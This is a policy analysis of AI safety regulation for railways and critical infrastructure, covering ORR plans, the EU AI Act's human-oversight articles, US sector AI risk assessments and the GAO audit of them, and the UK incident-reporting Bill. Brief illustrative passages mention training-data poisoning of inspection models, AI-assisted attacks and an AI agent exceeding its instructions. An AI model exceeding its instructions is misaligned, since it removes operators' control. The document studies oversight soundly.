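In its *Invitation to Tender (ITT) and Statement of Requirement* (2025), ORR sought a contractor to help draft both documents. It asked for principles based on railway and international standards, ways to bring safety and cybersecurity staff together, and "robust assurance mechanisms" for AI in safety-critical and other uses. It also wanted the contractor to consider human factors and, in the longer term, quantum computing. The contractor had about ten weeks and at most £25,000 to review past incidents and propose a strategy and a risk chapter. That is very little for such a broad subject,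 although ORR planned to use the results to inform its own strategy rather than simply adopt them.

The tender names two failures that ORR wants the industry to learn from, neither of which involved AI. One is the loss of speed limits on the Cambrian line. The other happened in August 2019, when several electricity generators disconnected at about the same time and the frequency of the power supply fell briefly. Safety systems on trains reacted to the drop, stranding 31 trains. An assessment that covered only the trains' equipment could have missed this risk, because the fault began on the power grid.

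ORR has also appointed a specialist in digital safety and developed an inspection tool with 63 questions for companies on subjects such as leadership, risk assessment, suppliers and staff competence. It first tried the tool on East Midlands trains. Inspectors can use questions like these to find out whether anyone in a company is responsible for an AI system, but they would also need to see test results to find out whether supervisors catch its errors.

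The third action could create a new risk. ORR will look at applicants using AI to produce evidence that they meet technical standards, assessment bodies using it to evaluate that evidence, and ORR itself using it to assess applications. Each use could save time. But if all three used the same language model, and it misread a clause in a standard, the applicant's mistake could get through two supposedly independent checks. This would be a common-cause failure in the approval process. The organisations could reduce the risk by using different models and by having engineers check a sample of the evidence without AI.

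The sixth action concerns regulatory sandboxes, which are trials run under agreed limits and close supervision by a regulator. ORR might use one where uncertainty about the rules is holding back a product, or it might instead talk to developers earlier or run a small trial of the approval process. It plans to find suitable cases through the industry's pathfinder projects. For the crossing software, a sandbox could run for six months at two crossings, with signallers making their own decision before they saw the software's answer. This would measure how often the signallers and the software each missed an object, without exposing the public to extra risk.

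### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU has gone further than Britain. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places detailed duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. The Act has two ways of classifying a system as high-risk, and it uses a different one for railways than for most other infrastructure.

Annex III, which lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, doesn't mention railways. For critical infrastructure, it covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

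The Act's introduction describes these safety components as directly protecting infrastructure, people or property, but not being necessary for the system to function. One example it gives is monitoring water pressure. The description leaves some uncertainty about AI that runs the infrastructure. A model that warns of dangerous pressure in a water main clearly fits, but one that chooses which power lines to disconnect may count as part of normal operation, even though a wrong choice could contribute to a blackout.

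For systems in this category, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the AI effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
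- intervene or stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is one of the few legal provisions that mention automation bias by name, and its requirements match much of what experiments show about supervision. However, a person who is aware of automation bias can still miss errors, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that must be caught. Stopping the AI may also leave the infrastructure unsafe. If an operator halts software that is managing an overloaded power grid, the lines remain overloaded even though the software is in a safe state.

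Article 14 concerns the design of the system. Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A water company that bought a well-designed system but left an untrained employee to oversee it would therefore still break the law.

### Why the Act reaches railways indirectly

Railway products come under Annex I of the EU AI Act, which lists existing EU product laws. Section B of that annex includes the rail interoperability directive, which underlies the European rules for authorising mainline trains and signalling. An AI safety component in a product covered by a listed law can be high-risk if an outside body must assess the product. But almost none of the Act's duties apply directly to products in Section B.

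Instead, Article 106 of the Act adds a sentence to the rail directive. When the European Commission writes certain new railway rules on AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. These include Article 14 and requirements on data, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. So the maker of an AI obstacle detector for a mainline train has to comply with railway rules, which may later contain a version of Article 14, rather than with Article 14 itself.

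The phrase "take into account" leaves room for adaptation. Copying Article 14 literally would make little sense for a driverless train's emergency braking, which cannot wait for a supervisor. Railway rules could instead give the remote supervisor the information and authority to decide what happens after the train has braked. But the Commission could also write weak rules or take years to write them.

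The indirect route also leaves out the Act's Article 26 duty to assign competent people to oversight, because the Commission does not have to take it into account. Existing European rules on safety management systems and staff competence partly cover the same duty. The gap may be larger for metros and trams. The rail interoperability directive excludes them, and Annex III names road traffic but not urban railways, so an AI safety component in a driverless metro may fall outside both routes, although national safety law would still apply.

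Amendments to the Act in 2026 postponed the main duties, which were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for Annex I systems.

| Infrastructure | Route through the Act | Human oversight under Article 14 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure | Annex III | Applies directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Mainline railways | Annex I, Section B | Applies only through future railway rules | 2 August 2028 for Annex I classification; the duty itself depends on the railway rules |

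The Act generally does not cover high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A water company that installs an AI system in early 2027 could therefore use it for years without the maker having to meet Article 14. As with the Common Safety Method, whether the duties apply depends largely on when a series of model updates adds up to a significant change.

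### How the United States regulates rail automation

American rail safety rules are more prescriptive than British ones. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) often specifies what railways must inspect, how often and by what method. A railway that wants to work differently can apply for a waiver, which the agency may grant if it is in the public interest and consistent with railway safety. The FRA has used waivers to let automated measurements replace some visual track inspections.

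The main strength of this approach is that the conditions are public, including the defect limits beyond which a railway must return to more frequent inspections. A British company could set similar limits in its own safety management system, but the public might never see them. The weakness is that each waiver covers only the practice the railway has asked to change.

In 2005 the FRA adopted a broader rule for computer-based signalling and train control. A railway must submit a safety plan and show that the new equipment will not make the line riskier. An appendix on the design of controls and displays addresses over-reliance on automation. Designers must keep the operator actively involved, show what the system has done and why, and give advance warning when the operator will need to act. These requirements are nearly two decades older than the EU AI Act and more specific than anything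 in ROGS, but they do not require railways to measure how many errors operators catch.

In 2024 the agency adopted a separate rule that generally required two crew members on a train. The rule had exceptions, and railways could seek approval for smaller crews by submitting a risk assessment. In January 2025 the agency approved staged tests in Georgia of self-driving, battery-powered freight vehicles made by Parallel Systems. The United States therefore relies on a mix of older general rules, individual permissions and trials, and has no single law on AI in railways.

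### Adapting existing law or adding duties for AI

In Britain, ORR, the Department for Transport and the industry technology body GBRX all favour adapting existing law. According to ORR, GBRX believes that regulating AI on the railway doesn't require wholly new ways to assess safety. Stephanie Tobyn, ORR's director of strategy, said the regulator was offering companies "regulatory stability".

The Cambrian failure is a good argument for this position. It involved ordinary software, so a general duty to manage risk covered it, but duties that applied only to AI would not have. A separate law would also have to distinguish AI from other software. If two tools set the same routes and endangered the same people, only the one that used machine learning would face the stricter rules. Existing law also makes it easier to adapt oversight to the hazard. For example, a stop button is much more useful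 on a tool that advises signallers than on one that balances a power grid.

EU lawmakers support AI-specific duties, at least for the sectors in Annex III. The European aviation regulator has also proposed detailed specifications for AI, and the Alstom engineers want dedicated safety specifications for railways. The case for such rules is that machine learning creates problems that older rules did not anticipate. Nobody can read a trained model's rules, its performance can decline without any change to its code, and its accuracy depends on data that the railway may never see.

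The last problem is especially hard to solve under ROGS, which puts most duties on the operator. A small train company may not be able to make a large supplier disclose its training data or warn of every update. ROGS does require contractors and others to cooperate on safety, and the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 puts general duties on suppliers of equipment for use at work. The EU AI Act is more specific, and for systems it covers directly, the maker must document the system, manage the quality of its data and explain its limits to users.

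Much of the disagreement is about whether companies will do what a general duty implies but does not spell out. On the Cambrian line, the law already required the companies to control the risk, yet nobody wrote down that the screen needed its own source of data. ORR's review of ROGS also found low awareness of existing standards and guidance. Both facts suggest that general duties alone are not enough, but they don't show that Britain needs a separate AI law, because ORR could spell out its expectations in the guidance due in December.

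For a tool such as the crossing software, the guidance could tell companies to measure how many of the AI's errors signallers catch, repeat the test after significant updates or changes in workload, and get the information they need from the supplier before signing a contract. Inspectors could then ask for the results. If companies still relied on untested human approval, the government would have a strong case for making these tests a legal requirement, and the planned consultation on human and organisational factors would be a suitable place to propose it.

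## How sector risk assessments reach national security bodies

Safety regulators mostly look at one company or product at a time. A government also needs to know whether railways, power grids and waterworks share an AI weakness, and whether a hostile state could exploit it. The government can ask each sector to assess its risks in advance, or it can collect reports after incidents. The United States tried sector assessments in 2024 and has since dropped the requirement. Britain is close to passing a law that strengthens incident reporting.

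### The American reporting chain

The United States divides its critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. Each has at least one sector risk management agency (SRMA), a federal agency that leads the sector's risk management. Transport has two: the Department of Transportation and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which works through the Transportation Security Administration and the Coast Guard.

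An SRMA gathers information, offers expertise and coordinates with companies, most of which take part voluntarily. A safety regulator such as the Federal Railroad Administration, by contrast, can require a railway to inspect its track twice a week and penalise it for failing to. The Department of Transportation does both jobs under different laws, since it is an SRMA and the Federal Railroad Administration is part of it.

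In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the SRMAs to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. The process had four steps:

1. CISA, which is part of DHS, gave the SRMAs a template.
2. Each SRMA described how its sector used AI or might use it, what could go wrong and how to reduce the risk.
3. The SRMAs sent their assessments to DHS by 29 January 2024, about 90 days after the order. They had to repeat the exercise every year.
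4. CISA compared the sectors, and DHS used the comparison to write guidelines for infrastructure companies.

Nine agencies produced 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for a subsector. DHS leads several sectors, so it wrote some of the assessments it received.

CISA's guidance sorted the risks into three categories. The railway examples here are illustrative.

| Category | Railway example |
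|---|---|
| Attacks using AI | A hacker uses a language model to write a program that interferes with the controller of a points machine |
| Attacks on AI | Someone alters training photographs so that an inspection model misses one kind of crack |
| Failures in AI design and implementation | Engineers train an obstacle detector on summer images, and it misses people in snow |

The categories separate causes that need different remedies, but staff may not know the cause when something goes wrong. If a camera system stops reporting trespassers, a tampered model and a dirty lens could look the same at first. On the Cambrian line, investigators never established for certain why the speed limits disappeared. A railway may therefore have to report an AI failure before it knows which category the failure belongs to.

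### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked all 17 assessments against six tests drawn from federal guidance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the results.

| Test | Assessments that fully met it | Where the others fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Explains its method | 15 | Two left out elements such as their sources |
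| Lists uses of AI | 17 | None did |
| Identifies risks, including threats, weaknesses, likelihood and impact | 0 | Only one gave likelihoods |
| Rates the level of each risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and impact |
| Lists remedies | 16 | One listed none |
| Matches remedies to risks | 0 | Seven did so partly and ten not at all |

The agencies did well at listing items but badly at comparing or connecting them. One assessment mentioned multiple strategies for keeping a network reliable but didn't name them. Another offered remedies for attacks that use AI but didn't link the remedies to particular risks.

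It is important to match remedies to risks because a remedy that works for one risk can be useless against another. One assessment recommended a kill switch for compromised AI systems. On a railway, that would work for a hacked planning tool, because signallers could go back to setting routes themselves. It would not help if an obstacle detector stopped recognising people without warning, because nobody would know to use the switch.

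The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and the lack of data on a fast-changing technology. Their template also did not ask them to estimate likelihood, rate the level of risk or match remedies to risks, the three things they failed to do. The audit is therefore stronger evidence that the template was badly designed than that the agencies were incompetent.

GAO checked whether each element was present but not whether it was correct, so an assessment could have received a perfect score even if the agency had invented its likelihoods.

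CISA issued a better template in August 2024. CISA asked agencies to match remedies to uses of AI and suggested measuring risk with percentages or rankings, but GAO found that the template still didn't fully cover likelihood. GAO recommended that DHS fix this and share the result with every sector risk management agency (SRMA). DHS agreed and expected to finish by 31 March 2025.

### Ranking two signalling risks

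A made-up example shows why the missing likelihoods matter. Suppose a railway faces two AI risks:

- **Outage:** an attacker shuts down the planning tool at a busy control centre, causing £2 million of delay.
- **Collision:** an AI tool writes an error into signalling data, it gets through every check, and two trains collide, at a cost of £300 million.

A list based on impact puts the collision first, and a list based on likelihood puts the outage first. Multiplying the two gives an average cost per year:

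| Risk | Chance per year | Cost if it happens | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 1 in 5 | £2 million | £400,000 |
| Collision | 1 in 2,000 | £300 million | £150,000 |

Suppose £100,000 a year would pay for a measure that halves either risk. Halving the outage risk saves £200,000 a year on average, while halving the collision risk saves only £75,000. But if the chance of a collision were 1 in 500, its average cost would be £600,000, and halving that would save £300,000. The collision becomes the larger of the two risks when its chance rises above 1 in 750.

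A government may reasonably spend more to prevent a disaster with many deaths than to prevent delays with the same average cost. It still needs to estimate how likely the disaster is, because there are far more conceivable disasters than it can afford to prevent.

*Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, describes a US national programme that, after 2009, judged assets by the deaths, economic loss, length of evacuation and damage to national security that losing them would cause. By May 2021 its list had 1,404 entries, 88 of them in the top group. GAO reported in 2022 that CISA and other users found the results of little use.

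Contributors to an earlier list, DHS's database of important assets, used different methods. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations separately. Between 2003 and 2006, the database grew from 160 entries to 77,069, including petting zoos. AI assessments could easily have the same problem. If a planning tool is used at 40 control centres, one railway might count it as a single use of AI and another might count 40. A single entry would hide how widely the tool was used, while 40 entries might hide that one bad update could affect every centre.

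### Why likelihood is hard to estimate

Rare failures happen too seldom for their probability to be estimated by counting them. To show with 95% confidence that the collision in the example has a chance below 1 in 750 a year, the railway would need about 2,250 years (3 × 750) of operation without one. A hundred similar railways could reach that total in 22.5 years by pooling their records, but their suppliers would have replaced the AI tool many times by then.

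Attacks are harder still, because attackers respond to defences. If a railway prevents all accidental failures at 39 of its 40 equally failure-prone control centres, the total number of these failures falls by 97.5%. If it makes the same 39 centres impossible to hack, attackers may target the fortieth instead, and the number of attacks might hardly change.

The chance of an attack can also depend on events far from the railway. GAO cites a February 2024 warning that Chinese state-backed hackers were trying to gain access to infrastructure networks that they could use in a major crisis or conflict. How likely they are to use that access next year depends largely on how likely such a crisis is, which a transport agency has no special ability to estimate. Many targets could also fail at once, so adding up separate estimates for railways, power and water would understate the damage.

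There is good reason to send sector assessments to national security bodies. The transport agency knows more about what would happen if a control centre failed, while intelligence agencies know more about who might attack it, and rating the risk requires both kinds of knowledge.

Intelligence judgements tend to be broad, however. In *Cyber chief*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. This is a useful reason to spend more on security in general, but a railway choosing between protecting a planning tool and checking signalling data needs a risk estimate for each.

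Some engineers would rather leave a likelihood blank than write down a number they can't defend, but whoever divides up the budget will then be relying on an unwritten guess. A range represents what is known more accurately than either a blank or a single figure. If the chance of the collision lies between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20,000, its average cost is between £15,000 and £1.5 million a year. If the chance of the outage lies between 1 in 2 and 1 in 20, its average cost is between £100,000 and £1 million. These ranges overlap, so they don't settle which risk comes first. They show that the collision estimate is more uncertain, and that better evidence about how many data errors get through checking would be worth paying for.

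### What happened to the American assessments

The annual assessments lasted for one full round before the policy behind them changed.

| Date | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 | The annual requirement ended, days before the second round was due |
| March 2025 | Executive Order 14239 called for states and local governments to take more responsibility for preparedness | DHS paused work under a 2024 national security memorandum on infrastructure |
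| February 2026 | GAO's recommendation was still open | DHS expected to finish the guidance by 31 March 2027, two years later than first planned |
| June 2026 | President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security | It set up voluntary cooperation on cybersecurity |

The paused memorandum had confirmed the 16 sectors and their sector risk management agencies (SRMAs), and required DHS to write a national infrastructure risk plan every two years. According to GAO's later update on its recommendation, DHS did not expect final guidance from the federal review until June 2026, and agencies would then need more time to plan and carry out the guidance.

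No federal rule now appears to require a separate AI assessment for each sector. A law passed in January 2021 still requires sector risk management agencies (SRMAs) to assess risks to their sectors in general, and an agency can include AI if it chooses. But the law doesn't require the annual AI report that the cancelled order did. If DHS finishes its guidance in 2027, it may have a better template for AI assessments, but agencies still wouldn't have to write them.

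The June 2026 order takes a different approach. Sidley's *Cyber Strategy at the AI Frontier*, a law firm's summary, describes three main measures for infrastructure:

- CISA must help operators, including local utilities, get access to AI tools for cyber defence.
- The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies share newly found software weaknesses and distribute fixes.
- Security agencies must develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

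The 2023 order began with how each sector used AI, whereas the 2026 order begins with what the most advanced models can do. The newer approach suits attacks using AI, because one capable model could threaten every sector at once, but it offers little help with design flaws. An obstacle detector that misses people in snow needn't involve an advanced language model or a software weakness hackers could exploit, so the tests and the clearinghouse would probably miss the problem.

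Giving more responsibility to the states could also make shared faults harder to find. A freight railway may use one AI inspection tool in 20 states. If each state assesses only the track within its borders, 20 officials could each see a small local risk, and none would see that a single faulty update could affect the whole network.

### Britain's risk registers

The British government's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of threats to the country. It scores sudden events, such as major floods, for likelihood and impact. In a February 2026 written answer, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge, and that a separate Chronic Risks Analysis also covers it.

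AI is in some ways a chronic risk, since its effects on work or public trust may build up over years. But "AI" is too broad a category to score like a flood. A failed update that disables 40 control centres in one morning is a sudden event, and planners could roughly estimate its likelihood and impact. A railway cannot tell from a general entry for AI whether to prepare for such a failure.

The government's technology department has its own AI risk register. According to Jarvis, the register covers risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. When an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include those scenarios, Jarvis did not commit to including them.

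These registers are for government planning, so they do not replace the safety assessment a railway makes before introducing a new tool. The rail regulator's planned risk chapter on digital systems is closer to that kind of assessment. A national register is more useful for problems that no single company can solve, such as finding extra signallers when the same software fails everywhere.

### Incident reports under the new Bill

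Regulations from 2018 require providers of essential services, including mainline railways, to report serious incidents affecting their computer systems. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would strengthen these regulations. Railways in Great Britain send these reports to the Department for Transport rather than to the safety regulator, ORR.

Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) describes the new timetable, under which a company would have 24 hours from learning of an incident to send basic facts and 72 hours to send a fuller report. Both would go to the regulator and the NCSC. Companies would also have to report some significant incidents that compromised a system's security without immediately disrupting the service.

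The Bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The House of Commons considered changes made by the House of Lords on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December.

A reporting law has an advantage over the American assessments because it produces evidence of what has gone wrong. But the reports cover only failures that have already happened and that someone has noticed. On the Cambrian line, nobody could have reported the missing speed limits until a driver noticed the problem.

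### Whether to flag machine-learning failures

PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, told Parliament in January that the Bill would miss important AI failures. It points out that regulators decide which incidents are serious enough to report by considering the number of people affected, the length and extent of the disruption, and the area involved. These criteria measure the effect of a failure, not its cause.

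The group describes a scenario in which a machine-learning system fails in an unfamiliar way and the regulator records it as an ordinary outage. Nobody recognises the pattern, and the same kind of model later fails in the same way at another company, where it may do more harm.

PauseAI UK proposed three changes:

1. Count an incident as significant if a machine-learning system helped to cause a kind of failure not seen before in that sector, even if someone prevented the harm.
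2. Require the report to describe the system and its part in the incident.
3. Make the national cyber incident team, a role the NCSC performs, send the technical details to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours. The institute is the government body that tests advanced AI.

An MP later asked whether the Bill's criteria would capture new kinds of machine-learning failure. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan replied in a written answer in March 2026 that companies must report any incident that meets the threshold "regardless of the cause", including machine learning.

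The reply covers large incidents but not small ones that reveal a serious weakness. Suppose 40 control centres use the same planning tool, and it fails once at each centre in a year. If every failure is too brief to meet the threshold, the regulator receives no reports. Under PauseAI UK's proposal, the first centre would report a new kind of failure, and the other 39 could receive a warning. The Cambrian failure is an example without AI, since it hurt nobody but exposed a dangerous weakness in the design.

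Narayan's position also has advantages. With a single threshold, a company doesn't have to work out whether machine learning was involved before it reports, which may be hard if a supplier has built a model into a larger product. The first full report is due after 72 hours, when the cause may still be unknown, so an early machine-learning flag would often be a guess. Companies would need a simple way to correct it later.

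The words "not previously observed" could also cause trouble, because a signaller can't know what has gone wrong at every other railway. PauseAI UK expects regulators to keep a shared list of known failures, and wants companies to report when they are in doubt. Reporting when in doubt would catch more new problems but could make them harder to find among minor ones. If companies sent 1,000 reports a year and each took two hours to read, reading them would occupy one person full-time for more than a year, before anyone investigated the important ones.

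The AI Security Institute may not be the best body to review every flagged report. Its more than 100 technical specialists concentrate on the most advanced models. They would be well placed to examine an AI agent that had exceeded its instructions, but railway engineers should examine a model that misreads the current in a points machine. A sensible version of the proposal would send every flagged report to the sector's regulator and pass on only those with lessons for other sectors.

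PauseAI UK considers a different gap more important. It says the Bill does not require companies to be able to switch off a compromised AI system or to have a replacement ready. A company without a replacement has a reason to keep a dangerous system running, because switching it off would stop the service. The argument is strong in the case of railways, where switching off a planning tool is safe only if enough signallers can take over.

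The government has since moved some way towards the group's position. In October, Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that ministers were considering how to identify and report near misses, understand AI incidents and share the lessons. They were also planning how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. A week later, the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

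Later regulations will set the details after consultation with industry, so passing the Bill will not by itself settle which AI failures a railway must report. Pressure for broader rules continues. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety.

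### Secrecy and what operators get back

Governments have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. A list of control centres that depend on one poorly protected AI tool would be very useful to an attacker. Companies may also report less if they expect bad publicity, lawsuits or penalties.

GAO therefore did not say which agency or sector produced each result. An American railway cannot tell from the audit whether the transport assessment was the one that gave likelihoods or the one that listed no remedies. Secrecy also makes it harder for outside engineers to correct mistakes.

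In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security ended a legal framework that American companies and agencies had used for almost 20 years to discuss infrastructure risks in confidence. A year later, the Congressional Research Service noted press reports that officials were considering a replacement. Without such protection, a railway may be less willing to tell the government about a weakness it has not yet fixed.

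Companies received some information back from the 2024 assessments. DHS's guidelines that April drew on more than 150 beneficial uses of AI that the agencies had identified. CISA's review found that sectors mostly used AI to support work that was already partly automated. Among other remedies, the agencies suggested validating data and models and having people monitor automated processes.

This advice is sound but too general for a railway to act on. The joint guidance of December 2025 is more detailed, but it is also written for every sector.

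Incident reports could produce more specific warnings. The British Bill would let regulators, intelligence agencies and the police share information. Cyber Exchange's *What are the key areas of focus of government’s Cyber Security* calls this sharing fundamental to the system. The Bill would also require certain technology suppliers to notify customers that an incident had probably harmed. If the rule covered a planning tool's supplier and the tool failed at one control centre, the supplier would have to tell that centre. It might not tell the other 39, because nothing had happened to them yet, although they would have the most to gain from a warning.

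The government also plans to restrict cross-border sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This group includes many of the countries that use the same signalling suppliers as Britain, but not Japan or South Korea.

A regulator can warn railways about a failure without revealing where it happened. Suppose a camera system at one level crossing reports "clear" when low sun hides a person. The regulator could tell every user of that software which version has the fault, what light causes it and how to test for it. It could also say that signallers should ignore the "clear" message near sunrise and sunset until the supplier fixes the fault. An attacker would learn from the warning too, so the regulator might send it privately to the affected railways first and publish it after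 the fix. Britain's rail accident investigators already publish detailed accounts of equipment failures, and their report on the Cambrian line failure explains the fault well enough for engineers elsewhere to look for it in their own systems.
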